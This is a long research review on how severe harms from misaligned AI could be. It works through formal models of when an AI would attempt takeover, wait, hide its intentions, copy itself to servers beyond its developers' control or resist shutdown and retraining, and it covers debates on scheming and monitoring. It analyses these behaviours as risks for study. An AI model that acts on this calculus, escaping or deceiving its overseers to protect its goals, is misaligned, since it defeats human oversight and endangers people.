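*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal, which helps answer the objection that real agents make mistakes. Its result covers a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. It does less to answer Thorstad, because it is still based on counting possible settings and does not show which ones training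 would produce. The theorems also do not supply a probability distribution over desires. Gallow, replying to critics online, agreed that the random draw of desires was the place to object, but asked which distribution they would use instead.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a narrower version of the claim. On its simplest definition, one option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other would and more. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction, because a surviving agent can get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither option gives more power under this definition and the theory makes no prediction.

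Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, since an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could better achieve almost any goal. But it also means the theory is most informative about the top of the severity scale. It predicts little about an agent that could seize only one company's servers.

### The treacherous turn

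In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described how a misaligned AI could do no visible harm until it does enormous harm, which he called the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it behaves well, because bad behaviour would lead people to retrain it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of good aims, because an AI with bad aims would behave well too. The incident record would also show no harm before the takeover, so a curve fitted to it would not capture the danger, just as a curve fitted to past terrorism does not capture a kind of attack that has never happened.

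Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether ordinary training could produce an AI that performs well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that it would, if standard methods were used on long, varied real-world tasks to train a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than people and understands its own situation. The main reason for worry is that a wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to behave this way. But doing so may not serve those goals. Planning a deception takes effort that could hurt the AI's performance, and training might change its goals anyway. The chance of gaining power later, or the amount of power, might also be too small to justify the effort.

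### When takeover is worth attempting

A later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), sets out what would have to be true for an AI to attempt a takeover rationally. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and further its goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

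If all this holds, the decision depends on how much the AI values its best peaceful alternative, how much it values a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith describes these factors in words, but they fit into one inequality. Let B be the value of the best peaceful alternative and F the value of a failed attempt. Let T be the value of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there. If the chance of success is s, an attempt is worth more than holding back when

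s > (B − F)/(T − F)

The right-hand side is the success threshold. It rises when the peaceful alternative improves or when failure becomes worse, and it falls when success becomes more valuable.

This comparison matters little in the classic argument for catastrophe, because the argument assumes an AI so capable that it could take over easily, in many ways, and would almost certainly succeed. If s is close to 1, even a slight preference for takeover is enough to make the AI attempt it, and the AI hardly needs to consider failure. If it objects to killing or lying, it can look for a route that avoids both. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends very heavily on this assumption about the AI's capability.

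In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes over the world to make sure that it has made at least one paperclip. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, that takeover would make it completely sure, and that a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip. It would then attempt takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.9%. More generally, an AI that is nearly sure it has met its goal will gamble only if the expected loss from failure is very small.

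A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the peaceful alternative could be very good even for an AI that shares none of our values. It could sell its labour, become rich and buy a huge number of paperclips, without the losses and risks of a war. Takeover's advantage over compromise might also shrink as takeover became easier. Another commenter replied that people should also worry about lawful routes to disaster, such as an AI that uses mass persuasion or gets permission for ruinous pollution. The existence of such routes matters at least as much to the severity curve as whether they are lawful. An AI that trades and lobbies could end up with 5% of the world's resources, or 40%, and a model in which an AI can only comply or take over excludes those outcomes.

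### Saklakov's two options

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives the choice an explicit form. A misaligned AI earns a reward r at each step while it operates. As long as people remain in control, there is a probability p at each step that they will shut it down, after which it earns nothing. If it complies forever, its expected reward is

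r + g(1 − p)r + g²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − g(1 − p))

Each extra step multiplies the reward by g, because the AI discounts the future, and by 1 − p, because it might not survive.

The AI can also take over at once. That costs it C and the current step's reward, but from the next step onwards it earns r forever with no risk of shutdown. Takeover is therefore worth

gr/(1 − g) − C

With g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, compliance is worth about 50r and takeover 99r − C, so the AI should take over if C is less than about 49 steps' reward. For a less patient AI, with g = 0.9, the threshold is less than four steps' reward even if the risk of shutdown is 10% at every step. With g = 0.5, the AI would not take over even if C were zero and the risk were 50%, because it gives too little weight to the future rewards that takeover would protect.

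Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, and people know this, they have a reason to shut it down first. The AI can expect that, which gives it more reason to act. Saklakov concludes that stable peace is possible only if the AI would be worse off after attempting a takeover.

Saklakov also overstates the theorem by Turner and colleagues, citing it as proof that almost every reward function gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The theorem guarantees only that shutdown is the best choice in no more than half of the shuffles, and in a small environment it can be the best choice in a substantial share of them. But the calculation doesn't depend on the theorem, because Saklakov assumes that operating earns a reward and being shut down earns nothing.

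The two end states are also assumptions. In this model, an AI either complies until people shut it down or takes over, and takeover always succeeds. No choice of g, p, r or C could produce a failed rebellion or a partial loss of control. A severity curve drawn from the model would therefore show no outcomes between these two extremes.

### If takeover can fail

A small change makes failure possible. Suppose that a takeover succeeds with probability s, that failure means immediate shutdown, and that C is zero. Takeover is then worth s × gr/(1 − g). Setting this equal to the value of compliance gives the success threshold:

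s* = (1 − g)/[g(1 − g(1 − p))]

This is the same rule as in Carlsmith's framework, with F equal to zero. The reward r cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the AI's patience and the risk of shutdown. In the table, g is always 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of compliance | Success threshold | Attempts that fail, for an AI exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | 0.92 | 8% |
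| 1% | 50r | 0.51 | 49% |
| 10% | 9r | 0.09 | 91% |

An AI that sees no threat to itself makes an attempt only if it is nearly certain to win, so a population of such AIs would make few attempts, nearly all successful. An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it makes an attempt even with a 10% chance of winning. A population of these AIs would make many attempts, most of which could fail.

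The model cannot be used to estimate how much harm a failed takeover would do, because it specifies what failure is worth to the AI and not the damage to everyone else. A failed attempt could cut off internet access for an afternoon or start a war that kills millions. If failures varied that widely, the severity curve for threatened AIs might have plenty of probability between the extremes. The gap in the middle of the curve would be clearest for AIs that are not threatened, which attempt takeover only when failure is unlikely.

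The calculation also shows a drawback of threatening to shut an AI down. Raising the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step removes a misaligned AI sooner, but it also gives an AI with a 20% chance of success a reason to attempt takeover when it would otherwise have complied. Saklakov's cycle of mutual suspicion would push in this direction. Making takeover harder doesn't have this side effect, because it lowers s without making compliance less attractive. A credible promise from developers not to shut down an AI that behaved well would raise the threshold, but it would also leave a misaligned AI running for longer.

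Partial measures can change the result even for an ideal agent. Suppose that an AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown could secretly copy itself to servers its developers don't control, which would cut the risk to 0.1%. Copying itself is worth about 86r if it takes one step, works 95% of the time, and leads to shutdown when it fails. A full takeover with a 70% chance of success is worth 69r, and compliance is worth 50r, so the AI would copy itself. It would then be safer, so the chance of success it needs to justify a full takeover would rise from 51% to 92%, and it might stay at this intermediate stage for a long time.

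An escaped AI that is hard to shut down but does not rule the world falls between the two end states. An ideal agent can therefore produce intermediate outcomes if the model includes intermediate options. Takeover is still the agent's best option when it requires few resources and is nearly certain to succeed, so the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that takeover is easy.

### Whether the agent can afford to wait

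The success threshold compares acting now with never acting. That comparison is sufficient in a model where nothing changes over time, because if takeover is worth attempting at all, delay only adds risk. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting could make success more likely or reduce what the agent loses by attempting it. Bostrom's treacherous turn is such a case, because the AI holds back in the expectation that it will be stronger later.

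To include waiting, let s be the chance of success now and s′ the chance one step later. An AI that waits earns r in the meantime but might not survive to make its attempt. It should wait for at least one more step if

r + g(1 − p) × s′ × gr/(1 − g) > s × gr/(1 − g)

Suppose that the AI starts with no chance of success and gains one percentage point per step, so that success is certain after 100 steps. With g still at 0.99, the best plan leads to these results:

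| Risk of shutdown per step | Chance of success at which the AI acts | People shut it down first | It acts and fails | It takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| 10% | 18% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

At a 1% risk, the AI no longer attempts a takeover with a 51% chance of success. It waits until success is certain, although it will probably be shut down first. Because it makes no attempts that could fail, the only possible results are an early shutdown and a complete takeover, without the intermediate outcomes that failed attempts had made possible. Even at a 10% risk, the AI waits until its chance of success is twice what it would have accepted if that chance were fixed.

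The result depends on how fast the AI's chance of success improves. If that chance rose by only half a percentage point per step, the AI facing a 1% risk would act at about a 75% chance of success instead of waiting for certainty, and about a quarter of its attempts would fail. If its chance stopped improving altogether, the threshold for acting would return to 0.51.

Besides shutdown, the risk p includes the chance that developers abandon the AI for a newer model that performs better, or that further training changes its goals. For an AI that cares only about its present goal, acquiring a very different one is about as bad as being shut down, because nobody will then pursue the present goal. The AI might accept a small change if it became much more capable as a result. Training could change its goals quickly, and an AI that expected this might attempt a takeover long before it was likely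 to win. The first attempts could then come from fairly weak systems that were good at some tasks and poor at others, and people would have a chance to see attempts fail before one succeeded.

An AI might try to protect its goals by performing well in training, so that training would change them less. As Carlsmith warned, this may not work, because training continues to adjust a system that performs well, and its goals could drift as a side effect.

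An ideal agent may also not need to protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality, or choosing effective means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve those ends. Gallow, by contrast, finds that randomly drawn desires favour their own preservation in many simple decisions. The answer affects how long an AI would wait before gambling. Suppose that at each step it faced a 1% risk of shutdown and a 9% risk that training would change its goals. It would gamble at an 18% chance of success if it treated both as losses, but would wait until success was certain if it counted only shutdown as a loss.

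## Whether real AI systems meet the assumptions of the ideal agent

The ideal agent that produces two peaks in the severity curve has consistent goals, gains little from anything short of total control, waits as long as it needs to, and never reveals its intentions. Real AI systems may depart from each of these assumptions. Some departures would make outcomes of intermediate severity more likely, while others would barely change the curve.

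### Whether capable agents must be coherent

An agent is coherent here if it maximises expected utility, meaning that it acts as if it gave every possible outcome a number, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and picked the action with the highest total. According to a popular argument, advanced AI will be coherent because incoherent agents lose things they value. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three pence less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, so, according to the argument, they will remove weaknesses like this until the AI is coherent.

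People who argue this way often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse than it could have by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
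- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

An agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if it meets all four conditions. But the theorem is not about losses, so anyone who wants to show that breaking a condition leads to losses needs a separate argument.

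Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. If they had been exactly indifferent, adding the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. This person could in principle swap the egg and dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. They can prevent this by never taking something worse than an option they have already turned down. If an agent knows which trades are coming, this rule never requires it to act against its preferences. So an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump of this kind without maximising expected utility.

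A critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that people who cite the coherence theorems had merely left some out of their summaries. But the two agreed that these theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because someone also has to explain why the AI would have goals at all.

Bales suspects that a money pump, a series of trades that guarantees the agent a loss, works as an argument for completeness if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. Bales objects instead to continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest anyone has come is a case where the agent would pay a penny to remove any risk of some disaster, however small the risk. That may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent removes a risk in return.

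Bales also doubts that developers would remove every exploitable inconsistency from an AI's preferences. Company boards vote by majority, and a board of three can easily prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet competition has not driven companies with such boards out of business. To run a money pump on an AI, someone would need to know its preferences and control the goods it wanted. They could often gain more by fraud or threats, which coherence would not prevent. Making all of an AI's preferences consistent would also take effort and computing power that developers could use to improve its other skills.

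Another problem is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The fruit trader might value having a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, enough to pay three pence for that sequence. To predict a takeover, an analyst has to know something about what the AI wants, and expected utility theory doesn't provide that information.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, answers that this objection is only about outward behaviour. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. An AI with conflicting preferences likewise has a reason to change, if it can notice the conflict and do something about it, and Grace guesses that the change would tend to make it more goal-directed. Grace doesn't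 claim to know how strong this tendency is, and hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

Bales similarly concludes that development will push AI somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often. In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests this might happen if an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo considers this the most likely way for an AI to acquire goals that make takeover attractive.

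Gaps in an AI's preferences would blur the upper peak without removing it. Suppose one of its values favours a takeover attempt at any chance of success above 50%, another only above 90%, and it can't weigh the two against each other. It prefers takeover above 90% and compliance below 50%. In between it has no preference and might do either, so some attempts would fail. But if takeover is nearly certain to succeed, as in the classic argument, the gap makes no difference. It would protect people only if takeover required the AI to give up something it couldn't weigh against the gains, such as its honesty, because then no chance of success would be high enough to make it prefer takeover.

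### Erratic and systematic errors

An AI can also be incoherent in the simpler sense of acting differently on different tries. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI face the same situation and each has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action. If they err independently, about ten of them do harm. If they all err together, there is a 99% chance that none do harm and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of harmful actions is the same in both cases, but the distribution has two peaks only when the copies err together.

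Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error language models make. They generally ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers are right on average.

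They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of the safety questions differently on nearly every try.

In all these settings, errors were more erratic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder tasks also take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were much more erratic but about as successful.

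Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

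Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will be more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives, which they think their tasks did not have. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently. The models they tested also date from the first half of 2025, and the pattern may differ in the far more capable models released since.

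RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that this measure has little to do with whether an AI coherently pursues goals. A model that makes almost no errors can still score as highly incoherent if variance accounts for most of the little error it has.

The same problem arises with rare but deliberate misbehaviour. If a model has one right option and always chooses the same wrong one when it errs, the share of its squared error due to bias equals its error rate. An AI that behaved well 999 times and tried to seize control on the thousandth would therefore have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even if it followed a careful plan. RobertM also complains that the paper more or less assumes that AIs won't deceive people about their aims.

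RobertM also reads the results on size differently, finding that larger models were equally or less erratic than smaller ones in most of the experiments. Errors from Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, became less erratic with size on four of five groups of questions and slightly more erratic on the hardest group. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments do not settle whether the paper's conclusion is right.

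One of the paper's authors conceded in reply that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, which was closer to how consistent errors were across samples. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

Consistency across models also matters. Hägele and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Goel, Kim and others suggesting that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A model's answers can vary from run to run even when it shares weaknesses with other companies' models. The shared weaknesses are the greater worry for severity because they could make many systems fail together.

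Erratic errors can also turn the upper peak into a heavy tail. Suppose a takeover takes 100 steps, the harm done so far grows tenfold every ten steps, and at each step the AI might make a blunder that exposes it and ends the attempt.

| Chance of a blunder per step | Attempts that end in takeover | Chance that harm, having reached one size, grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
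| 10% | 1 in 38,000 | 35% |
| 20% | 1 in 5 billion | 11% |

The AI has the same goal in every row of the table. If it makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, nearly every attempt ends in takeover. If it makes a mistake once in five steps, harm follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.97, close to the pattern forecasters expect from misuse.

An AI that could notice and fix its blunders would belong in a higher row. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers over several tries reduced variance in proportion to the number of tries, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action. Having fewer steps would also raise the chance of success. If takeover were as easy as the classic argument assumes, and took only five steps, an AI that blundered at one step in ten would still succeed 59% of the time.

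### The value of a small share

An AI that can't take over the world has other ways to promote its values. Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that it could write essays or make videos, as people do. If it talks to billions of people every day, it could subtly take its values for granted in those conversations. In Grace's example, an AI that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a logo with both and attach it to a cause that people will want to spread.

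Grace argues that total control is not obviously a better trade-off than partial control. Taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future in expectation, because whoever holds that share may eventually lose it but might also end up with everything.

This removes the reason to treat total control as special, but it would not necessarily make an AI cautious. If the AI values the future in proportion to its share, a guaranteed 1% is worth as much as a 1% chance of everything. It should then attempt a takeover as soon as its chance of success rises above 1%. It would wait for better odds only if each additional part of the future were worth less to it than the one before. The table assumes that a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing.

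| Value of a share x, if everything is worth 1 | Value of a guaranteed 1% | Takeover is better if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 unless x is everything | 0 | 0% |
| x | 0.01 | 1% |
| √x | 0.1 | 10% |
| Fourth root of x | 0.32 | 32% |

An AI that had all it wanted at 1% would never gamble. The values a real AI gets from training determine which row fits it. The AI may also not have to choose, since it could build up influence now and use it in a takeover later, which would make its 1% a stage on the way to the upper peak.

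Online commenters on Grace's essay disagreed about whether intermediate shares would last. One argued that AIs might acquire 99.999% of the world's wealth through ordinary trade and leave the rest alone, because taking the last 0.001% by force could use up more resources than it gained. Another answered that leaving people with different aims even that much would be risky, because they might use it to regain control, and that AIs with so large an advantage in power could easily kill them.

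A third cited the historian Azar Gat's argument that war used to be profitable. Rome grew from perhaps 5 million people to more than 60 million by conquest, while roads and irrigation added little to output per head. Industrialization reversed this because war destroys factories and kills the experts who run them. An AI that could copy its best workers and rebuild quickly would lose less by fighting, so conquest might become profitable again.

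If small shares are worth having, Grace expects many AIs to pursue their aims openly instead of hiding them and waiting. That would give people more warning, but it could also lead to disaster without a takeover, if many AIs each shifted human values a little until people had lost most of what they once cared about. Some of the harm would then fall in the middle of the severity curve, and the worst of it could build up gradually.

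### Waiting and hiding

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, disputes the idea that misaligned AI would show no signs of trouble until it was ready to attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a sharp line between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025) calls the book's viewpoint "binary" and says reality is much more continuous. He expects AI to pass human level in different skills at different times, while people who use AI get better at defending themselves. He also expects developers to release many generations of models and give them steadily more responsibility. If alignment fails, he therefore expects a series of accidents whose size grows exponentially, long before one that could cause extinction.

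Barak finds it especially unlikely that AIs would be perfect at hiding their intentions while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak also objects to treating AI as a single entity, because if many copies are running, some may get caught even if they all make the right calculations. For example, if each of 1,000 copies had a 99% chance of hiding successfully, the chance that they all did would be about 1 in 23,000. This figure assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, but a trick that gets past a monitor once might also work for the other copies.

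Yudkowsky replied to Barak that the important difference is between failures that people can observe and learn from and cases in which "failure kills the observer". However smooth progress is, he argued, people must still apply what they learn from the first kind of failure to the second without a chance to test it there. The book's online supplement gives the analogy of someone who wants to make a man called Bob dictator of a country. Making Bob the pretend dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up.

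Barak thinks the real sequence would be more like putting Bob in charge of a town, then a province, then a country, with a chance to see how Bob behaved at each stage. Barak accepts that AI could eventually cause harm "up to an extinction level event" if deeply integrated systems all turned malicious at once. The disagreement is mainly about the middle of the curve, where Barak expects visible and growing disasters.

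Another reply to Barak described current safety methods as "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". On the severity curve, better methods might steadily lower the upper peak without moving it towards smaller harms. A developer could then make real progress every year in reducing the chance of the worst case without making it any less severe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Barak that people will probably be able to study scheming AIs (AIs that hide bad intentions) before such AIs become extremely dangerous. But capable schemers would try to avoid being studied. If AIs above some level of ability could reliably hide, and takeover became possible only at a much higher level, researchers could study only the schemers too weak to hide. They would have to hope that their findings applied to far stronger ones. The schemers just below the hiding level would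 be the most informative, but researchers would miss many of them. If a safety method seemed to work, researchers would not know whether it had stopped the scheming or made it harder to see.

Greenblatt also suggested that scheming AIs might be allied, so that each model would count a later model's takeover as its own. A model about to be replaced would then have no reason to make a desperate early attempt at takeover. Barak doubts that a model would both care only about takeover and identify with its successors. He agreed with Greenblatt that scheming is among the harder things to study, but still expects useful findings from current models, even if those findings show that the problem gets worse with scale.

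The empty middle also depends on the AI being patient. A commenter on Barak's essay imagined an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. A patient AI with a success threshold of 23% would behave well for 22 days and then make an all-out attempt. If the AI were instead impulsive, and each day made an attempt with a probability equal to its current chance of success, it would first act on about day 12, on average, and that attempt would fail 88% of the time. A population of impulsive AIs would therefore give people many failures to learn from, although some could do a lot of damage.

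Developers might be able to provoke an early attempt by making the AI overconfident. If they led the patient AI to overestimate its chances by five percentage points, it would act on day 18, when it had only an 18% chance of winning. But an AI that waited for 99% would act when its real chance was 94%, so this would do little against the most patient AIs. Developers would also need to know the AI's threshold and its estimate of its own chances, and the commenter doubted that they could measure either with confidence.

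Small failures alone can't show which view is right, because Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they will happen. Another commenter, who expected continuous but very fast progress, suggested a better test, which was to look for repeated cases in which an AI schemed against the company that made it, took over the company's data centre or won its leaders' trust, and then got caught. Deployed agents have since acted against their developers' wishes, though not on that scale.

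### Retraining as a filter

The two peaks could appear even if AIs were neither ideal nor patient. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that developers retrain or replace AIs that show unintended motives. An AI that openly seeks a little influence therefore tends to lose it, and the misaligned AIs that remain have either almost no power or enough to resist being changed.

Suppose that 1,000 misaligned AIs enter service every month, that each must spend a month at each of ten levels of power before developers can no longer correct it, and that developers catch half of the AIs at each level. At any time there would be 1,000 at the lowest level and only two at the tenth. But about one a month would get past the tenth level and stay there, so after five years about 50 would be beyond correction. The distribution of power would then have two peaks, without any of the AIs having to calculate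 a success threshold.

This filter acts on power and not directly on harm. Developers may notice an AI only after it has done damage, which could be of any size. They also have to correct the underlying motive, because an AI that learns only to avoid one kind of visible misbehaviour may keep its aims. For example, retraining against noticeable persuasion could leave subtler manipulation in place, and AIs that used it might hold moderate power for a long time.

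A different mechanism comes from a reply to Barak that compared AI takeover to exponential growth, which dies out if the growth factor is below one and explodes if it is above one. In a simple model of this, an AI spreads by copying itself, and the number of new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down follows a Poisson distribution with mean r. If r is 0.9, every outbreak ends, after an average of ten copies. If r is 1.1, 82% of outbreaks still die out, but the other 18% keep growing until something else stops them. If r is exactly 1, outbreak sizes have a heavy tail with an exponent of 0.5. Small changes in how quickly people shut copies down could therefore change the distribution of outbreak sizes from one with a heavy tail to one with two peaks.

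## Misuse modelled as the choices of strategic attackers

Modellers can reason about human attackers as they do about a misaligned AI, by asking what the attackers want and which of their options would best achieve it. Insurers' modellers turned to this approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because a count of earlier attacks was little help in predicting what enemies would do when they could study new security measures and plan around them. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, wrote that human intelligence and intent set terrorism apart from other catastrophes. Major proposed borrowing methods from wartime operations research, including game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

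In September 2002 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which builds catastrophe models for insurers, launched a game-theoretic model of terrorism in the United States. The model's architect, the mathematician Gordon Woo, told Insurance Journal that the usual probabilistic approach to natural catastrophes was "simply not up to the challenge".

### How the RMS model works

The model covers about 1,500 targets and 16 kinds of attack, from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons. Terrorism experts rank the targets by city and type according to how attractive they would be to al-Qaeda, considering their symbolic value, their fame in the Middle East and the likely losses. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo turns the ranking into numbers by assuming that a target's attractiveness, U, falls by a constant factor with each step down.

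The attackers then follow what Woo calls the path of least resistance. Terrorists who find one target well guarded can switch to another, whereas where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on which buildings are weakest. If the terrorists always chose the most attractive target, the defender could put all the guards there. They therefore choose at random, with probabilities that leave the defender nothing to gain by moving guards.

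The benefit of a little more defence at a target depends on the chance P that the attackers choose it, its attractiveness U, and how much the extra defence lowers their chance of success. The attackers' best plan makes the product of the three equal at every target. Woo assumes that the last of them shrinks as U to the power −λ, because attractive targets already have so much protection that more adds little. It follows that

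P is proportional to U^(λ−1)

If λ is 1.5, for example, attackers choose a target twice as often as one a quarter as attractive. Woo compares the result to the Gutenberg–Richter relation in seismology, in which earthquakes become rarer by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude.

The severity curve also depends on how many targets there are of each size. Suppose the sizes of the 1,500 targets follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth largest is a tenth the size of the largest, and that a target's attractiveness and potential losses are both proportional to its size.

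| λ | Chance that attackers choose the largest target | Chance that they choose one of the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 2 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 61% | 94% |

When λ is 1, attackers choose all targets equally often, and losses have a tail exponent of 1, the same as target sizes. When λ is 1.5, the exponent falls to 0.5. When λ is 3, most attacks are on the largest target, and the curve has a peak at the largest losses. A game-theoretic model can therefore produce either a heavy tail or a concentration of very large losses, depending on how well extra defences work at the most attractive targets.

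Woo thought that al-Qaeda's severity distribution had changed in this way. Before 9/11, the group could plan at leisure, and larger losses made a target more attractive, so the distribution was weighted towards heavy losses. Afterwards, pressure from security services made spectacular attacks harder. Woo expected al-Qaeda to turn to ready-made weapons and improvised explosives, partly because complex weapons require more people who could give the plan away, with dozens needed to assemble a nuclear detonator.

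The timing of attacks also depends on strategy. Woo considers attacks that cause more than $1 billion of losses or 500 deaths, and supposes that they succeed only while security is relaxed. In that state they occur at a rate of u per year. Each one leads to a crackdown, which wears off at a rate of v per year. The long-run rate of successful attacks is then

uv/(u + v)

If u is 1 and v is 0.25, terrorists wait an average of four years for security to relax and another year before they succeed, so a large attack happens every five years on average. The rate therefore depends on what happened recently, which breaks the stationarity assumption in the insurers' simplest model. Woo thought waiting was the best strategy for attackers who expected to go to paradise, and noted that Osama bin Laden was said to demand very high reliability from suicide missions.

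These calculations still need much judgement. Woo says that any terrorism model involves subjective probabilities, preferably from international experts, and must change with the attackers' aims. A group that wants publicity for a political cause may avoid very lethal weapons, because killing thousands of civilians could reduce its popular support.

### The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment

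In its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, in 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security instead used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors and other complex systems. A National Research Council committee reviewed the work, and Parnell, Borio and colleagues reported in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the assessment had failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The committee's report, published by the National Academies, also discussed exercises in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win.

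Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic assessment of terrorism risk in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They multiplied the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences, and offered the result as a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that terrorists are not fundamentally different from storms or machines in this respect.

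Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists may act on information the analyst doesn't have, or on the analysis itself. Suppose an agency ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because the agency will be ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they look too difficult, and choose the third. The two attacks ranked most likely would then have no chance of happening.

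In the main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. On the conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to work, so the defender should spend the whole budget on B.

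But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. If so, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it wouldn't and tries A instead. Defending only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The table uses their figures to calculate expected deaths for this case and two others. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

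| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths, all defence on B | Expected deaths, split defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

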